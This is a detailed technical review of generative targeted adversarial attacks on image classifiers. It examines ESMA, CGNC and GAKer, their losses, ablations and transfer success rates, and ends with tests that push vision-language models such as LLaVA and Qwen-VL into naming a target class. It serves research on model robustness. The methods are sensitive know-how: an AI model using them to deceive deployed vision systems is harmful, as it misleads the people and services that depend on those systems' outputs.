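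Gao and colleagues consider the last assumption reasonable for a small ball, but a small ball holds few images, and the first theorem needs many. With suitable step sizes, and for a limited number of steps, the second theorem gives

$$R_{t+1} - R^* \le \left(1 - \frac{2\tau}{t}\right)(R_t - R^*) + \text{an error term}$$

where $\tau$ grows with the density. A network whose training stops early should therefore have a lower loss in dense regions.

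The proof contains a mistake that undermines this conclusion. It takes the expected number of images from the ball in each training batch to be $n$, the number in the whole training set, which may be more than the batch can hold. For a training set of $N$ images and batches of $M$, the correct expectation is $Mn/N$. Over $T$ steps this gives

$$\tau = \max\!\left(\frac{n}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{2M}},\; 0\right)$$

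Gao and colleagues used batches of 128 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. With that batch size and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.108 for a single step, and it grows with the number of steps. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the training set, which is less than this term, so $\tau$ is zero for every ball and the bound no longer depends on density. It is still plausible that similar images reinforce each other's updates, but the theorem does not establish this for a network like theirs.

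Even a correct version would only show that dense regions have low loss, but the attack relies on the converse, that low-loss images lie in dense regions. An isolated image could also have low loss if it resembled no other class. In the experiment with points in the plane, low-loss points did often lie in dense regions.

For real images, the more useful evidence is a comparison of the surrogate's outputs with those of other networks, which does not rely on density. Gao and colleagues found that stricter selection of easy images raised the average similarity between these outputs but also made it more variable. If networks agree on easy images, those images are sensible targets whatever the reason for the agreement.

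The attack probably doesn't work by moving images into regions of pixel space where the target class is denser. Gao and colleagues measured the target-class density around 450 test images before and after the attack. At a perturbation budget of 16, the number of images in the upper half of their density scale rose only from 268 to 283, although the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on several victim networks.

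### Choosing the easy images

For each training image of a class, Gao and colleagues compute the surrogate's loss and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. A small gradient suggests that similar images also have a similar loss. They keep an image as an anchor only if its loss and gradient size are each below the $q$-th smallest in its class. In *Any Target Can be Offense*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) later found that low-loss images also work better when the generator receives a picture of the target.

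The main experiments set $q$ to 2. Taken literally, this gives each class at most one anchor, and only if the same image has both the lowest loss and the smallest gradient. Gao and colleagues refer to several anchors, so their implementation may be less strict, but a few images still represent a class of 1,300.

The surrogate's training also has to stop early, because a network that has fitted every training image has a low loss on all of them. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained classifier with early stopping at a patience of five, according to their code's documentation.

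They first tried anchors with iterative attacks on CIFAR-10, using three attacks and six pairings of surrogate and victim. Matching the surrogate's output to easy anchors beat matching it to randomly chosen ones by 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points, and beat ordinary cross-entropy by less than 0.9 points every time. The easy anchor is an average over the selected images, while the random one appears to be a single image, so averaging may account for some of the gain over random anchors.

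### Embedding the target and training the generator

ESMA has two training stages. The first gives each class $j$ an embedding $e_j$, a vector that the generator will receive as its condition. Gao and colleagues average the surrogate's outputs over the images of each class and measure the distances $D_{ij}$ between these averages. They turn the distances into shares,

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(D_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(D_{ik})}$$

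and compute shares $Q_{ij}$ from the distances between embeddings in the same way. Training then adjusts the embeddings to reduce

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}} + \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\log\frac{Q_{ij}}{P_{ij}}$$

together with a matching term for cosine similarities and a penalty on long vectors. Without the penalty, the embeddings can drift so far apart that some shares approach zero and the loss breaks down.

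Gao and colleagues added this stage because the generator otherwise learned slowly and sometimes gave several classes nearly the same embedding. They froze the embeddings after pre-training. The embeddings still form a table with one row per class, much like the vectors that C-GSP's mapping network produces, so a class absent from training has no entry.

In the second stage, they train a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small feature map and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of equal size. Inside its residual blocks, a small network converts the embedding to the right length and adds it to the image features $h$:

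$$h' = \mathrm{Conv}(h) + \mathrm{MLP}(e_c)$$

Like MANc and C-GSP, ESMA adds the same class-specific shift at every position, but it does so inside the residual blocks, so layers at different depths receive the target directly.

For each photograph, the trainer draws a target at random and skips the photograph if it already belongs to that class. Otherwise it picks an anchor $a$ of the target class and reduces

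$$d\big(f(a),\, f(\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon(W * G(x,c)))\big)$$

where $W$ is a Gaussian filter of size 3, as in C-GSP. This form, with the target class as an explicit input, follows Qi, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Deep Watermark Security*, a follow-up by members of the same group. The distance $d$ is the smooth L1 loss, which is half the squared difference for gaps below 1 and grows linearly beyond that. Gao and colleagues describe the matching as taking place in feature space, but they define $f$ as the surrogate's output with one number per class.

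This loss pulls on every class score, while cross-entropy nearly stops pulling once the target has won. Take these made-up scores for a photograph of a beagle with the target "viaduct":

| Class | Easy viaduct image | Perturbed beagle | Cross-entropy gradient | Smooth L1 gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viaduct | 18 | 14 | -0.007 | -1 |
| Steel arch bridge | 11 | 5 | 0.0001 | -1 |
| Castle | 8 | 4 | 0.00005 | -1 |
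| Beagle | -1 | 9 | 0.007 | 1 |

The surrogate already gives "viaduct" a probability of 99.3%, so cross-entropy provides little further gradient. Smooth L1 keeps lowering the score for "beagle" and raising the scores for "steel arch bridge" and "castle" to match the anchor's. That should help against a victim model that still gives "beagle" a high score.

### Ten targets, one network

The main test uses ten ImageNet classes, including goose, hippopotamus, cannon and French bulldog. Gao and colleagues trained on the 13,000 training images of these classes and attacked 450 validation images per target, taken from the other nine. The budget was 16. The table gives the average success rate over seven victims for each surrogate. RAP-LS is a 400-step iterative attack, and TTP uses a separate network for each target:

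| Surrogate | RAP-LS | C-GSP | TTP, ten networks | ESMA, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.7% | 36.9% | 43.1% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 34.6% | 41.2% | 45.1% | 50.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.4% | 30.2% | 34.7% | 38.9% |
| VGG-19 | 12.9% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 20.3% |

ESMA beat TTP in all 28 pairings of surrogate and victim, but its success rate varied widely. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reached 81 to 84% on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152, but only 21.3% on a vision transformer and 17.3% on Inception-ResNet-v2. Training against ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 together raised the rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 to 62.3%. Gao and colleagues also show two photographs, of a French bulldog and a Ford Model T, for which Google Lens returned the attacker's chosen subjects.

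This setting is easier than the usual test because the attacked photographs come from the same ten classes as the training images. It may also handicap TTP. Gao and colleagues added ten epochs to make up for the smaller training set, but 30 epochs of 13,000 images is 390,000 passes per network, compared with a million in the original recipe.

TTP beat ESMA on adversarially trained victims in all ten pairings of five surrogates, one of them an ensemble, with two victims. C-GSP beat ESMA in seven. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and an adversarially trained Inception-v3 as the victim, ESMA succeeded on 2.3% of attempts and TTP on 6.0%. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial training breaks the theory's assumption that surrogate and victim learn from the same distribution.

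As a remedy, they also matched the anchor to a mixture of the surrogate's outputs for a perturbed photograph and for a perturbed, randomly altered copy. With this change, ESMA beat TTP in nine of the ten pairings. TTP already trains on altered copies, so part of its earlier advantage may have come from them.

### Storage, training time and capacity

ESMA's generator has 4.40 million parameters, while TTP's ten networks have 7.84 million each, so ESMA needs about 6% of the storage. The saving in training time is much smaller. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ESMA took 22.8 hours on one graphics card and the ten TTP networks took 26.5. Gao and colleagues report that ESMA's training time averages 78.4% of TTP's, though the times they list for the four surrogates give about 82%.

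Sharing one network among the target classes saved little time because ESMA still perturbs about 351,000 images towards each target over 300 epochs, close to the number for a single TTP network. If every class needed that many, covering 1,000 classes at the same speed would take about 95 days. Storage would hardly grow, since each new class adds only an embedding.

These results weaken the claim that a shared generator does worse because it lacks capacity. On these ten targets, C-GSP did worse than the separate TTP networks, which is consistent with that claim, but ESMA did better than them with fewer parameters than a single TTP network. One network evidently had enough capacity for ten classes, so C-GSP's deficit must have had another cause. Gao and colleagues also trained ESMA's generator without pre-trained embeddings, and it performed markedly worse at every training length they tried.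 A shared network of adequate size can therefore still perform poorly because of how it learns to distinguish its targets.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the new objective, because ESMA also differs from C-GSP in its architecture and embeddings, and Gao and colleagues did not train their generator with cross-entropy for comparison. Choosing easy anchors over random ones helped the generator, but the small gains over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 suggest the objective may not account for most of ESMA's lead.

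Ten classes are also too few to test the decline that Yang and colleagues reported. Sun and colleagues later compared ESMA with C-GSP at 200 classes, and ESMA won with two surrogates and lost with a third.

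## 2024: describing the target class in text

C-GSP and ESMA each learn a table of vectors, one per target class, from the surrogate alone. In 2024, Fang and colleagues instead took the vectors from CLIP's text encoder in their CLIP-guided Generative Network with Cross-attention modules (CGNC). They argue that a generator given only a label learns little more than the surrogate's class boundaries. They think a phrase naming the class adds knowledge that does not depend on the surrogate and should therefore transfer better.

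### From a phrase to a perturbation

For the target "sea lion", CGNC works as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt "a photo of a sea lion" into a vector $e$ of 512 numbers.
2. A small network, the "purifier", reduces $e$ to a vector $e^*$ of 16 numbers. It consists of fully connected layers with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input.
3. The encoder turns the photograph into a feature map with $N'$ channels. The generator copies $e^*$ to every position and attaches it, which makes $N' + 16$ channels.
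4. The encoder shrinks this map, attaches $e^*$ again, and repeats the operation several times.
5. The decoder enlarges the map back to image size. Two cross-attention layers inside it bring in the original 512-number vector.
6. A tanh function keeps the decoder's output within the budget, as in C-GSP.

The second and third steps closely resemble C-GSP, which also compresses its condition and copies it across the feature map. CGNC adds the text, the repeated attachment and the second route through the decoder. The published formula for the last step lacks C-GSP's blurring filter, though the code may apply one. CGNC does fairly well against adversarially trained victim models, and Yang and colleagues got such results only by smoothing during training.

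The loss is ordinary cross-entropy towards the target class. Each training step perturbs a batch of photographs and an augmented copy of the batch, as in TTP, and passes both through the surrogate. Training lasts ten epochs on ImageNet, or about 12 million photographs plus their copies.

CLIP stays frozen, so each class always has the same vector. For a fixed list of targets, CLIP is therefore just another way to fill in the table, but it also lets an attacker get a row for a new class by typing its name.

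Training with text still requires the class label, because the loss uses the surrogate's score for that class. The text contains no images, so the generator still has to learn what a sea lion looks like from the surrogate's gradients. The text vector can indicate which classes are related, so a pattern learned for one might help with another, but there is little to share among eight quite different targets.

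### What the cross-attention layers compute

In the decoder, the image features supply the queries and the text vector $e$ supplies the keys and values. Fang and colleagues describe $e$ as one vector of 512 numbers per image. With only one key, the layer's output is $eW_v$ at every position, where $W_v$ is the learned matrix that produces the values. If the code follows the printed dimensions, the layer cannot match parts of the image with parts of the phrase. It inserts the same class-specific vector everywhere, much as MANc does, but later in the network.

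Such a layer can still be useful because it gives the decoder direct access to the target, which otherwise reaches it only through the encoder. Perturbation generators had already used cross-attention in 2023, when *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks With Pattern Injection* described DGTA-PI, a single-target generator with a convolution module guided by cross-attention.

### Results with eight targets

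Fang and colleagues used the usual eight-class test. Asterisks mark white-box results, which the averages leave out:

| Victim | C-GSP, Inception-v3 surrogate | CGNC, Inception-v3 surrogate | C-GSP, ResNet-152 surrogate | CGNC, ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 93.4%* | 96.0%* | 37.7% | 53.4% |
| Inception-v4 | 46.6% | 59.4% | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.7% | 48.1% | 20.3% | 34.2% |
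| ResNet-152 | 41.6% | 42.5% | 93.2%* | 95.9%* |
| DenseNet-121 | 46.4% | 63.0% | 64.2% | 85.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 62.2% |
| VGG-16 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 45.9% | 63.4% |
| Average | 42.7% | 52.8% | 40.5% | 58.4% |

CGNC leads on every victim model. Its average margin over C-GSP is 10.1 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 17.9 with ResNet-152. The first margin is doubtful, because it would be under 2 points using the 51.1% average that Yang and colleagues reported for C-GSP. SU, the strongest iterative attack in the comparison, averaged 4.3% and 12.8% with the two surrogates, respectively.

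CGNC's success rate depends heavily on the target class. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, its average over the six victims ranged from 46.0% for "barometer" to 75.6% for "rock python". The three natural targets, "rock python", "sea lion" and "fig", had higher averages than the five manufactured objects with both surrogates, but eight classes are too few to establish whether natural things are easier targets in general.

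Halving the perturbation budget from 16 to 8 cut CGNC's average success rate on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 from 67.5% to 27.4%, and C-GSP's from 49.3% to 19.2%. CGNC's lead shrank from 18.2 to 8.2 percentage points, but it succeeded about 1.4 times as often as C-GSP at both budgets.

CGNC also transfers to transformer-based models, whose architecture is quite unlike the surrogate's. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 19.5% of attempts against ViT-B/16 and on 48 to 60% against five other transformer-based networks, compared with 11.8% and 31 to 38% for C-GSP.

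### Victims trained or equipped to resist

Fang and colleagues also attacked six networks whose training should make them more robust. Two learned from adversarial examples. The other four are ResNet-50 networks that learned from altered pictures, such as "stylised" photographs with their natural textures replaced:

| Victim | C-GSP, Inception-v3 surrogate | CGNC, Inception-v3 surrogate | C-GSP, ResNet-152 surrogate | CGNC, ResNet-152 surrogate |
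|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarial training | 20.4% | 24.4% | 14.6% | 22.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | 18.0% | 22.5% | 16.0% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images only | 7.0% | 8.9% | 16.8% | 29.8% |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 33.8% | 40.8% | 60.3% | 79.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 44.6% | 52.2% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix augmentation | 22.0% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 63.8% |

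CGNC leads throughout, though by less than a percentage point in one case. Success rates are highest against ResNet-50 networks when the surrogate is ResNet-152, a larger member of the same family. They are much lower when the ResNet-50 was trained only on stylised images. Such a network is less able to rely on texture, which may be much of what a faint, repeated pattern imitates.

Cleaning the input before classification helped less than robust training. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate model, CGNC made an undefended DenseNet-121 predict the target class in 85.7% of attempts. JPEG compression reduced that rate to between 77 and 83%, depending on the quality setting, and Gaussian blur, the most effective of three smoothing filters, reduced it to 64.4%.

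### Training on everyday scenes and comics

Fang and colleagues also trained the generator on MS-COCO's everyday scenes or on comics, then perturbed 1,000 images from the same collection. The surrogate was ResNet-152 and the victim was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Success rates fell in both cases, much more with comics, but CGNC still outperformed C-GSP. Fang and colleagues credit the text for this, but they did not repeat the test with one-hot labels in CGNC's own network, so any of its other changes could be responsible.

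The test changed both the training images and the attacked images, so it doesn't show which change mattered more. A comic panel may also give a photograph classifier weaker evidence of what it depicts than a photograph would, making that evidence easier for a perturbation to override.

Fang and colleagues present this as a case in which the attacker knows nothing about the victim's training data. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, object that such tests leak information about that data, because the surrogate is trained on the same dataset as the victim. The objection is fair, since the surrogate was trained on ImageNet's sea lions and its gradients passed on information from that training. The test still shows that an attacker doesn't need ImageNet photographs once a classifier trained on them is available.

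The amount of training data also matters. With a quarter of ImageNet, CGNC averaged 37.9% from ResNet-152, and with half of it 45.8%, which beats C-GSP's 40.5% with the whole set. Going from three quarters of the data to all of it added 7.2 points to CGNC and 2.3 to C-GSP. If every run used ten epochs, the smaller sets also meant fewer updates, so shorter training may explain part of the effect.

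### How much the text contributes

Fang and colleagues attribute CGNC's advantage to the knowledge in CLIP's text embeddings. To test this they removed the cross-attention layers, and then also replaced the text with one-hot labels. Fang, Kong and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for "CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks"*, add the missing combination, which keeps the cross-attention layers but feeds them one-hot labels. All these tests used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the usual eight targets. The table gives averages over VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201:

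| Condition | Without cross-attention | With cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| Text embedding | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Without cross-attention, text scores only 1.7 points higher than one-hot labels. Fang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be chance. With cross-attention, the gap is 10.7 points. Adding the cross-attention layers raises the score by 6.3 points with text and lowers it by 2.7 with one-hot labels, so the benefit comes from combining text with cross-attention.

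Where the text enters the network also matters. The supplement describes a variant that drops the repeated attachment in the encoder, so text enters only through the decoder's cross-attention. It averages 61.5%, slightly more than the 59.2% for text that enters only through the encoder. Another variant removes the purifier and puts the unreduced text embedding into the encoder. It averages 53.2%, which is worse than using one-hot labels or giving the encoder no text. Copying 512 numbers to every position may overwhelm the image features.

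It is harder to explain why text and cross-attention work well together. If each image has a single text vector, the layer only looks up a vector for the class, which it could do equally well from a one-hot label. A linear layer can learn any eight outputs from eight one-hot vectors, or from eight text vectors if none is a linear combination of the others. The text therefore doesn't let the layer represent anything new for these eight targets, so it must help by changing how training proceeds.

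One possibility is that text vectors overlap. Prompts that all begin with "a photo of a" probably have similar embeddings, so a training step for one target would also change the output for the others. With one-hot labels, a step for "sea lion" adjusts only that label's weights in the layer. The scale of the numbers could matter too.

Neither explanation depends on what a sea lion is. There was already a hint of this in ESMA. Gao and colleagues found that their generator worked much better with pre-trained embeddings, which they derived from the surrogate's outputs without using any language.

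Fang and colleagues do not report a simple control in which the prompts are shuffled, so that "a photo of a sea lion" always stands for "barometer", for example. The vectors would be just as distinct but have the wrong meanings. If success stayed near 65%, the meaning of the text could not be what helps.

The ablation also shows that more than half of CGNC's lead over C-GSP does not depend on text. The comparison of the two methods and the ablation share three victim models, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, on which C-GSP averages 41.8%. CGNC with one-hot labels and no cross-attention reaches 51.7%. Using text instead raises this to 53.6%, and adding the cross-attention layers raises it to 59.7%.

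The version without text or cross-attention thus already achieves more than half of the 17.9-point lead. The repeated attachment in the encoder and the augmented copies are the obvious candidates to explain this. Restoring the attachment raised the full model's score by 3.9 points on the four victim models used in the ablation, but no test isolates the effect of the copies.

### Do the patterns look like the target?

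Fang and colleagues also cite the appearance of the perturbations as evidence. The patterns generated with the sea lion prompt resemble the animal, and they change when the prompt changes. They also repeated Yang and colleagues' experiment of showing classifiers the stretched perturbation without the photograph. Three black-box classifiers assigned higher confidence to the target class for CGNC's patterns than for C-GSP's.

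*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports less impressive results from the same kind of test. Victim classifiers assigned CGNC's stretched perturbations to the target class 3 to 22% of the time with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and 17 to 39% of the time with ResNet-152. The paper describes the patterns as mostly small and repetitive, with some features of the target. That fits a generator that has found textures several networks associate with a sea lion. It is weaker evidence that text teaches the generator how the whole class is distributed.

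### Up to 200 classes

Fang and colleagues trained CGNC and C-GSP with 8, 20, 50, 100 and 200 targets and measured success on the six black-box victims. These results clearly concern transfer, unlike the curves of Yang and colleagues. Success fell for both methods as the number of targets grew, though with Inception-v3 as the surrogate it fell more smoothly for CGNC. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 200 targets, CGNC's success rate was 14.71 points higher than C-GSP's.

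They conclude from this that an attacker could cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes with five CGNC networks of 200 classes each. They claim these would perform comparably to twenty C-GSP networks of 50 classes each, so an attacker would train and store a quarter as many networks. But they seem to infer this from the curves, and they report no test over all 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues ran such a test with their twenty networks and averaged 29.1%. The 200 classes that Fang and colleagues chose may be easier or harder than the other 800.

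The paper cites its lead over C-GSP at 200 classes as further proof that the text matters. Text should help more with 200 ImageNet classes than with eight, because the larger set is likely to include several dogs, birds and vehicles, and related classes have related text embeddings. But with ResNet-152 the lead was 17.9 points at eight classes, so it did not widen as classes were added. It may have grown as a proportion, since C-GSP's success rate fell.

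Fang and colleagues tested one-hot labels only with eight targets. More than half of CGNC's lead in that setting did not come from text or cross-attention, so the same could be true with 200 classes. Training CGNC with 200 one-hot labels would show whether it is.

Less training per class could again explain part of the decline. In ten epochs of ImageNet, the generator trains on about 1.5 million photographs per target when there are eight targets, but only about 60,000 when there are 200. Fang and colleagues do not mention training longer for larger sets of targets.

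### The wording of the prompt

CGNC uses one template for every class, and Fang and colleagues did not compare it with any other template. They acknowledge that the word "photo" may limit the method on stylised images. They suggest averaging the embeddings of many templates, such as "a sculpture of a" and "an art of", from a list of eighty that CLIP's developers recommend. They also suggest learning the prompt by adjusting its vectors through training on a related task such as classification. They leave both ideas to future work.

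Class names can also be ambiguous, especially when there are a thousand of them. ImageNet uses "crane" for both a bird and a machine, which are separate classes. "A photo of a crane" gives both the same embedding, so the generator could not target one rather than the other. One-hot labels don't have this problem, and an attacker using text can avoid it with a more specific name.

Dual-Flow, the 2025 generator by Chen and colleagues, keeps CGNC's template and also passes CLIP's text embedding through cross-attention. The embedding goes into Stable Diffusion, a large image generator previously trained on captioned pictures, so its cross-attention layers were already trained to use text. Chen and colleagues hope to use what the network learned about the target classes during that training.

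On the usual eight-class test with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow averaged 74.0% on black-box victims, compared with CGNC's 52.8%. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the averages were 70.8% and 58.4%. On the six robustly trained networks, Dual-Flow averaged 62.3% with Inception-v3 and 66.9% with ResNet-152, compared with CGNC's 28.6% and 51.1%. The text probably does not explain these gains, since both methods use the same phrases. Chen and colleagues did not test one-hot labels, other prompts or more than eight targets, so their results do not show how much a text condition helps.

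### Prompts for classes absent from training

Fang and colleagues did not test prompts for unseen classes in either the paper or the supplement.

Gonçalves and colleagues later trained CGNC on 200 ImageNet classes and gave it prompts for the other 800. Its success rate on black-box victim models was between 0.2 and 2.1%.

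## 2024 to 2026: attacking classes left out of training

CGNC gets some information about an unseen class from its text prompt, whereas a generator conditioned on one-hot labels gets none. The weights attached to the unseen class's label are never trained and stay random, so an attacker who selects that class gets a pattern unrelated to it.

Sun and colleagues trained C-GSP on 200 ImageNet classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 87.06% of the time for those 200 classes and 0.05% of the time for the other 800. ResNet-50 assigned 0.03% of the photographs to the chosen unseen class even without an attack.

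The generator GAKer takes a picture of the target instead of a label. Its developers believe they were the first to try targeted attacks on classes that a generator never trained for.

### From a target image to a perturbation

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a horse to pass for a totem pole and has a picture of a totem pole. GAKer proceeds as follows:

1. The surrogate, without its final classification layer, turns the target image into a feature vector, which has 2,048 numbers in the case of ResNet-50. The surrogate's weights stay frozen.
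2. Two linear layers with a nonlinearity between them transform this vector.
3. The photograph enters a U-Net like ESMA's, which combines the transformed vector with the image features at each residual block.
4. The U-Net outputs a perturbed image, and clipping keeps every pixel within 16 of its original value.

The training loss compares feature vectors and contains no class labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(F(x'),\,F(x_t)\big) + \alpha\,D\big(F(x'-x),\,F(x_t)\big), \qquad D(a,b) = 1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

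Here $F$ is the surrogate without its last layer, $x$ the photograph, $x'$ its perturbed version and $x_t$ the target image. The distance $D$ is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. If the perturbed photograph's features have a cosine of 0.6 with the target's, and the features of the perturbation alone have a cosine of 0.4 with them, the loss at $\alpha = 0.5$ is $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. Sun's group tried five values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and 0.5 worked best.

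The second term trains the generator to produce perturbations that a network classifies as the target class even without the photograph. Yang and colleagues had noticed that several networks classified C-GSP's perturbations this way.

A loss of this kind can work for a new class because the surrogate's last layer scores each class by the product $d_c \cdot h$ of the class's weight vector and the image's features, plus a constant. If the perturbed photograph's features were exactly $k$ times those of the target image, every product would also be $k$ times as large, and the surrogate would rank the classes in nearly the same order for both images. For every class, the generator must therefore produce a faint pattern whose features point in a given direction. If it learns to do this in general, it should also be able to do it for the direction of a new class.

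GAKer also trains on far more conditions than CGNC. It uses 325 pictures of each of 200 classes, which gives 65,000 feature vectors, while CGNC has one text vector per class. GAKer's condition comes from the same feature space as its loss, whereas CGNC has to learn from only 200 examples how CLIP's vectors relate to patterns that the surrogate recognises. Either difference could explain why image features worked so much better. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same split of classes, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 2.45% for CGNC on the surrogate and 1.66% on ResNet-152. GAKer reached 41.69% and 23.05%.

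### Success on the 800 unseen classes

The table shows GAKer's success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. DeiT is a vision transformer, like ViT, and CLIP acts as a classifier here:

| Network | 200 seen classes | 800 unseen classes | Unseen as a share of seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 96.61% | 41.69% | 43% |
| VGG-19 | 82.20% | 26.02% | 32% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.95% | 23.80% | 29% |
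| ResNet-152 | 83.36% | 23.05% | 28% |
| CLIP | 20.13% | 4.36% | 22% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.27% | 5.85% | 17% |
| DeiT | 50.31% | 4.99% | 10% |
| ViT | 20.84% | 1.44% | 7% |
| Average of the seven victims | 53.3% | 12.8% | 24% |

The paper's text gives 41.69% as the result on VGG-19, but its table lists that figure for ResNet-50 itself.

Much of the drop already appears on the surrogate, where success falls by more than half. Perturbations for unseen classes also transfer less well. Their average success on the victims is only 31% of their success on the surrogate, compared with 55% for seen classes. At the seen-class rate of transfer, the unseen average on the victims would be about 23%, so roughly 30 of the 40.5 points lost there come from the weaker attack on the surrogate and 10 from poorer transfer. The poorer transfer is to be expected if unseen targets outscore other classes by smaller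 margins on the surrogate, because a small lead is easily reversed on another network.

Success also fell with the other two surrogates. With DenseNet-121, it fell from 90.91% to 40.31% on the surrogate itself and from 44.9% to 12.5% on average over the seven victims. With VGG-19, it fell from 97.61% to 43.25% on the surrogate and from 16.0% to 5.5% on average over the victims.

Gonçalves and colleagues later tested the ResNet-50 version on two more victim models and measured 13.40% on EfficientNet and 11.49% on GoogLeNet for unseen classes. Their table misstates two of GAKer's results with VGG-19 as the surrogate, giving 2.28% for ViT and 10.20% for DeiT, where Sun and colleagues report 0.51% and 2.55%.

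Adversarial training protected some victims far better than others. An adversarially trained Inception-v3 predicted the unseen target class in 5.95% of attempts, about the same as the ordinary Inception-v3. Three victims trained on adversarial examples from several networks did so in 3.2 to 4.1% of attempts. Gonçalves and colleagues also attacked two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and GAKer never exceeded 0.16% on either with any of the three surrogates. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it reached 11.05% with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 23.10% with DenseNet-121.

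Success also varied widely among the 800 classes. Most exceeded 50%, presumably on ResNet-50 itself. The average was 41.69%, so the rest must have averaged below about 33%.

### Other differences between the seen and unseen classes

Part of the gap may come from how the target images were chosen, rather than from whether the generator trained on the class. For a seen class, Sun and colleagues always used the training image with the lowest classification loss. GAKer trains on the 325 lowest-loss images of each class, so its generator had already trained on that image's exact feature vector. For an unseen class, Sun and colleagues picked one of ten low-loss validation images at random.

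The seen-class test therefore uses a picture and a class from training, while the unseen-class test changes both. A test with new pictures of seen classes would show how much of the drop in success comes from changing the picture alone.

The training classes also differ. Sun's group chose theirs greedily, starting with a random class and repeatedly adding the class least similar on average to those already chosen. They represented each class by the average of its feature vectors. Compared with random selection, this procedure raised success on seen classes by 16.52 points on ResNet-152.

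The procedure probably also widens the gap between seen and unseen classes, because it picks dissimilar classes and leaves many similar ones, such as similar breeds of dog, among the 800. Yang and colleagues had found that similar classes make a generator's task harder, and a victim model can also confuse them. Sun's group reports the benefit of the greedy choice only for seen classes, so it may not help with unseen ones. Training on a random 200 classes and testing on the rest would give a fairer measure of the gap.

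### How many classes and target images

Sun and colleagues trained generators on different numbers of classes, up to 500, and tested them all on the same 500 unseen classes. Success on unseen classes was low with 10 or 50 training classes. With 500, half of ImageNet's classes, it reached 49.45% on the surrogate, the network the generator was trained against. The group settled on 200 classes because they judged that more would add little for the extra training.

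They also varied the number of target images per class from 1 to 1,300. Success was highest with 325 images, lower with fewer, and slightly lower with more. They attribute the lower success with fewer images to a lack of variety, and the slight drop with more to noisy images. Because they added images in order of increasing loss, larger sets also had worse images on average, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their quality. The weaker results with few images fit the idea that the generator needs many different feature vectors to learn a general rule.

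GAKer saves a good deal of training time but succeeds less often on new classes. In the paper's scenario, an attacker receives the 1,000 ImageNet classes in five batches of 200. GAKer trains once, for about 132 hours on one graphics card. C-GSP trains again for each batch, which takes 370 hours, and TTP needs 13,100 hours to train its 1,000 networks. But retraining lets C-GSP train on every class, and its average success rate on seen classes across the seven victim models was 35.6%, nearly three times GAKer's rate on unseen classes.

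### Yes-or-no questions to vision-language models

For unseen classes, the paper's highest black-box rates come from LLaVA and Qwen-VL, two models that answer questions about images. Sun and colleagues asked them in three different wordings whether an image contained the target class, and told them to begin with "yes" or "no". The table gives the share of "yes" answers for unseen classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

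| Attack | Qwen-VL | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 8.15% | 7.02% |
| C-GSP | 12.50% | 13.85% |
| SU, an iterative attack | 35.36% | 42.73% |
| GAKer | 52.60% | 56.45% |

These rates are far above the 4.36% that GAKer achieved on CLIP, although LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder. The questions are an easier test because a classifier must score the target above every other label, whereas LLaVA can answer yes when asked about a totem pole and yes again when asked about a horse in the same picture.

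LLaVA still recognised the original class in 76.59% of GAKer's images. If the questions about the original and target classes covered the same images, LLaVA answered "yes" to both for at least 33% of them, and Qwen-VL did so for at least 19%. In these cases the perturbation made the model report the target class without stopping it from reporting the original.

The C-GSP row is a control because C-GSP cannot aim at an unseen class. Its perturbations still raised the share of "yes" answers by 4 to 7 points, so some of GAKer's effect may come from disturbing the image in general. Most of it must be specific to the target, since GAKer's share is about 40 points higher than C-GSP's.

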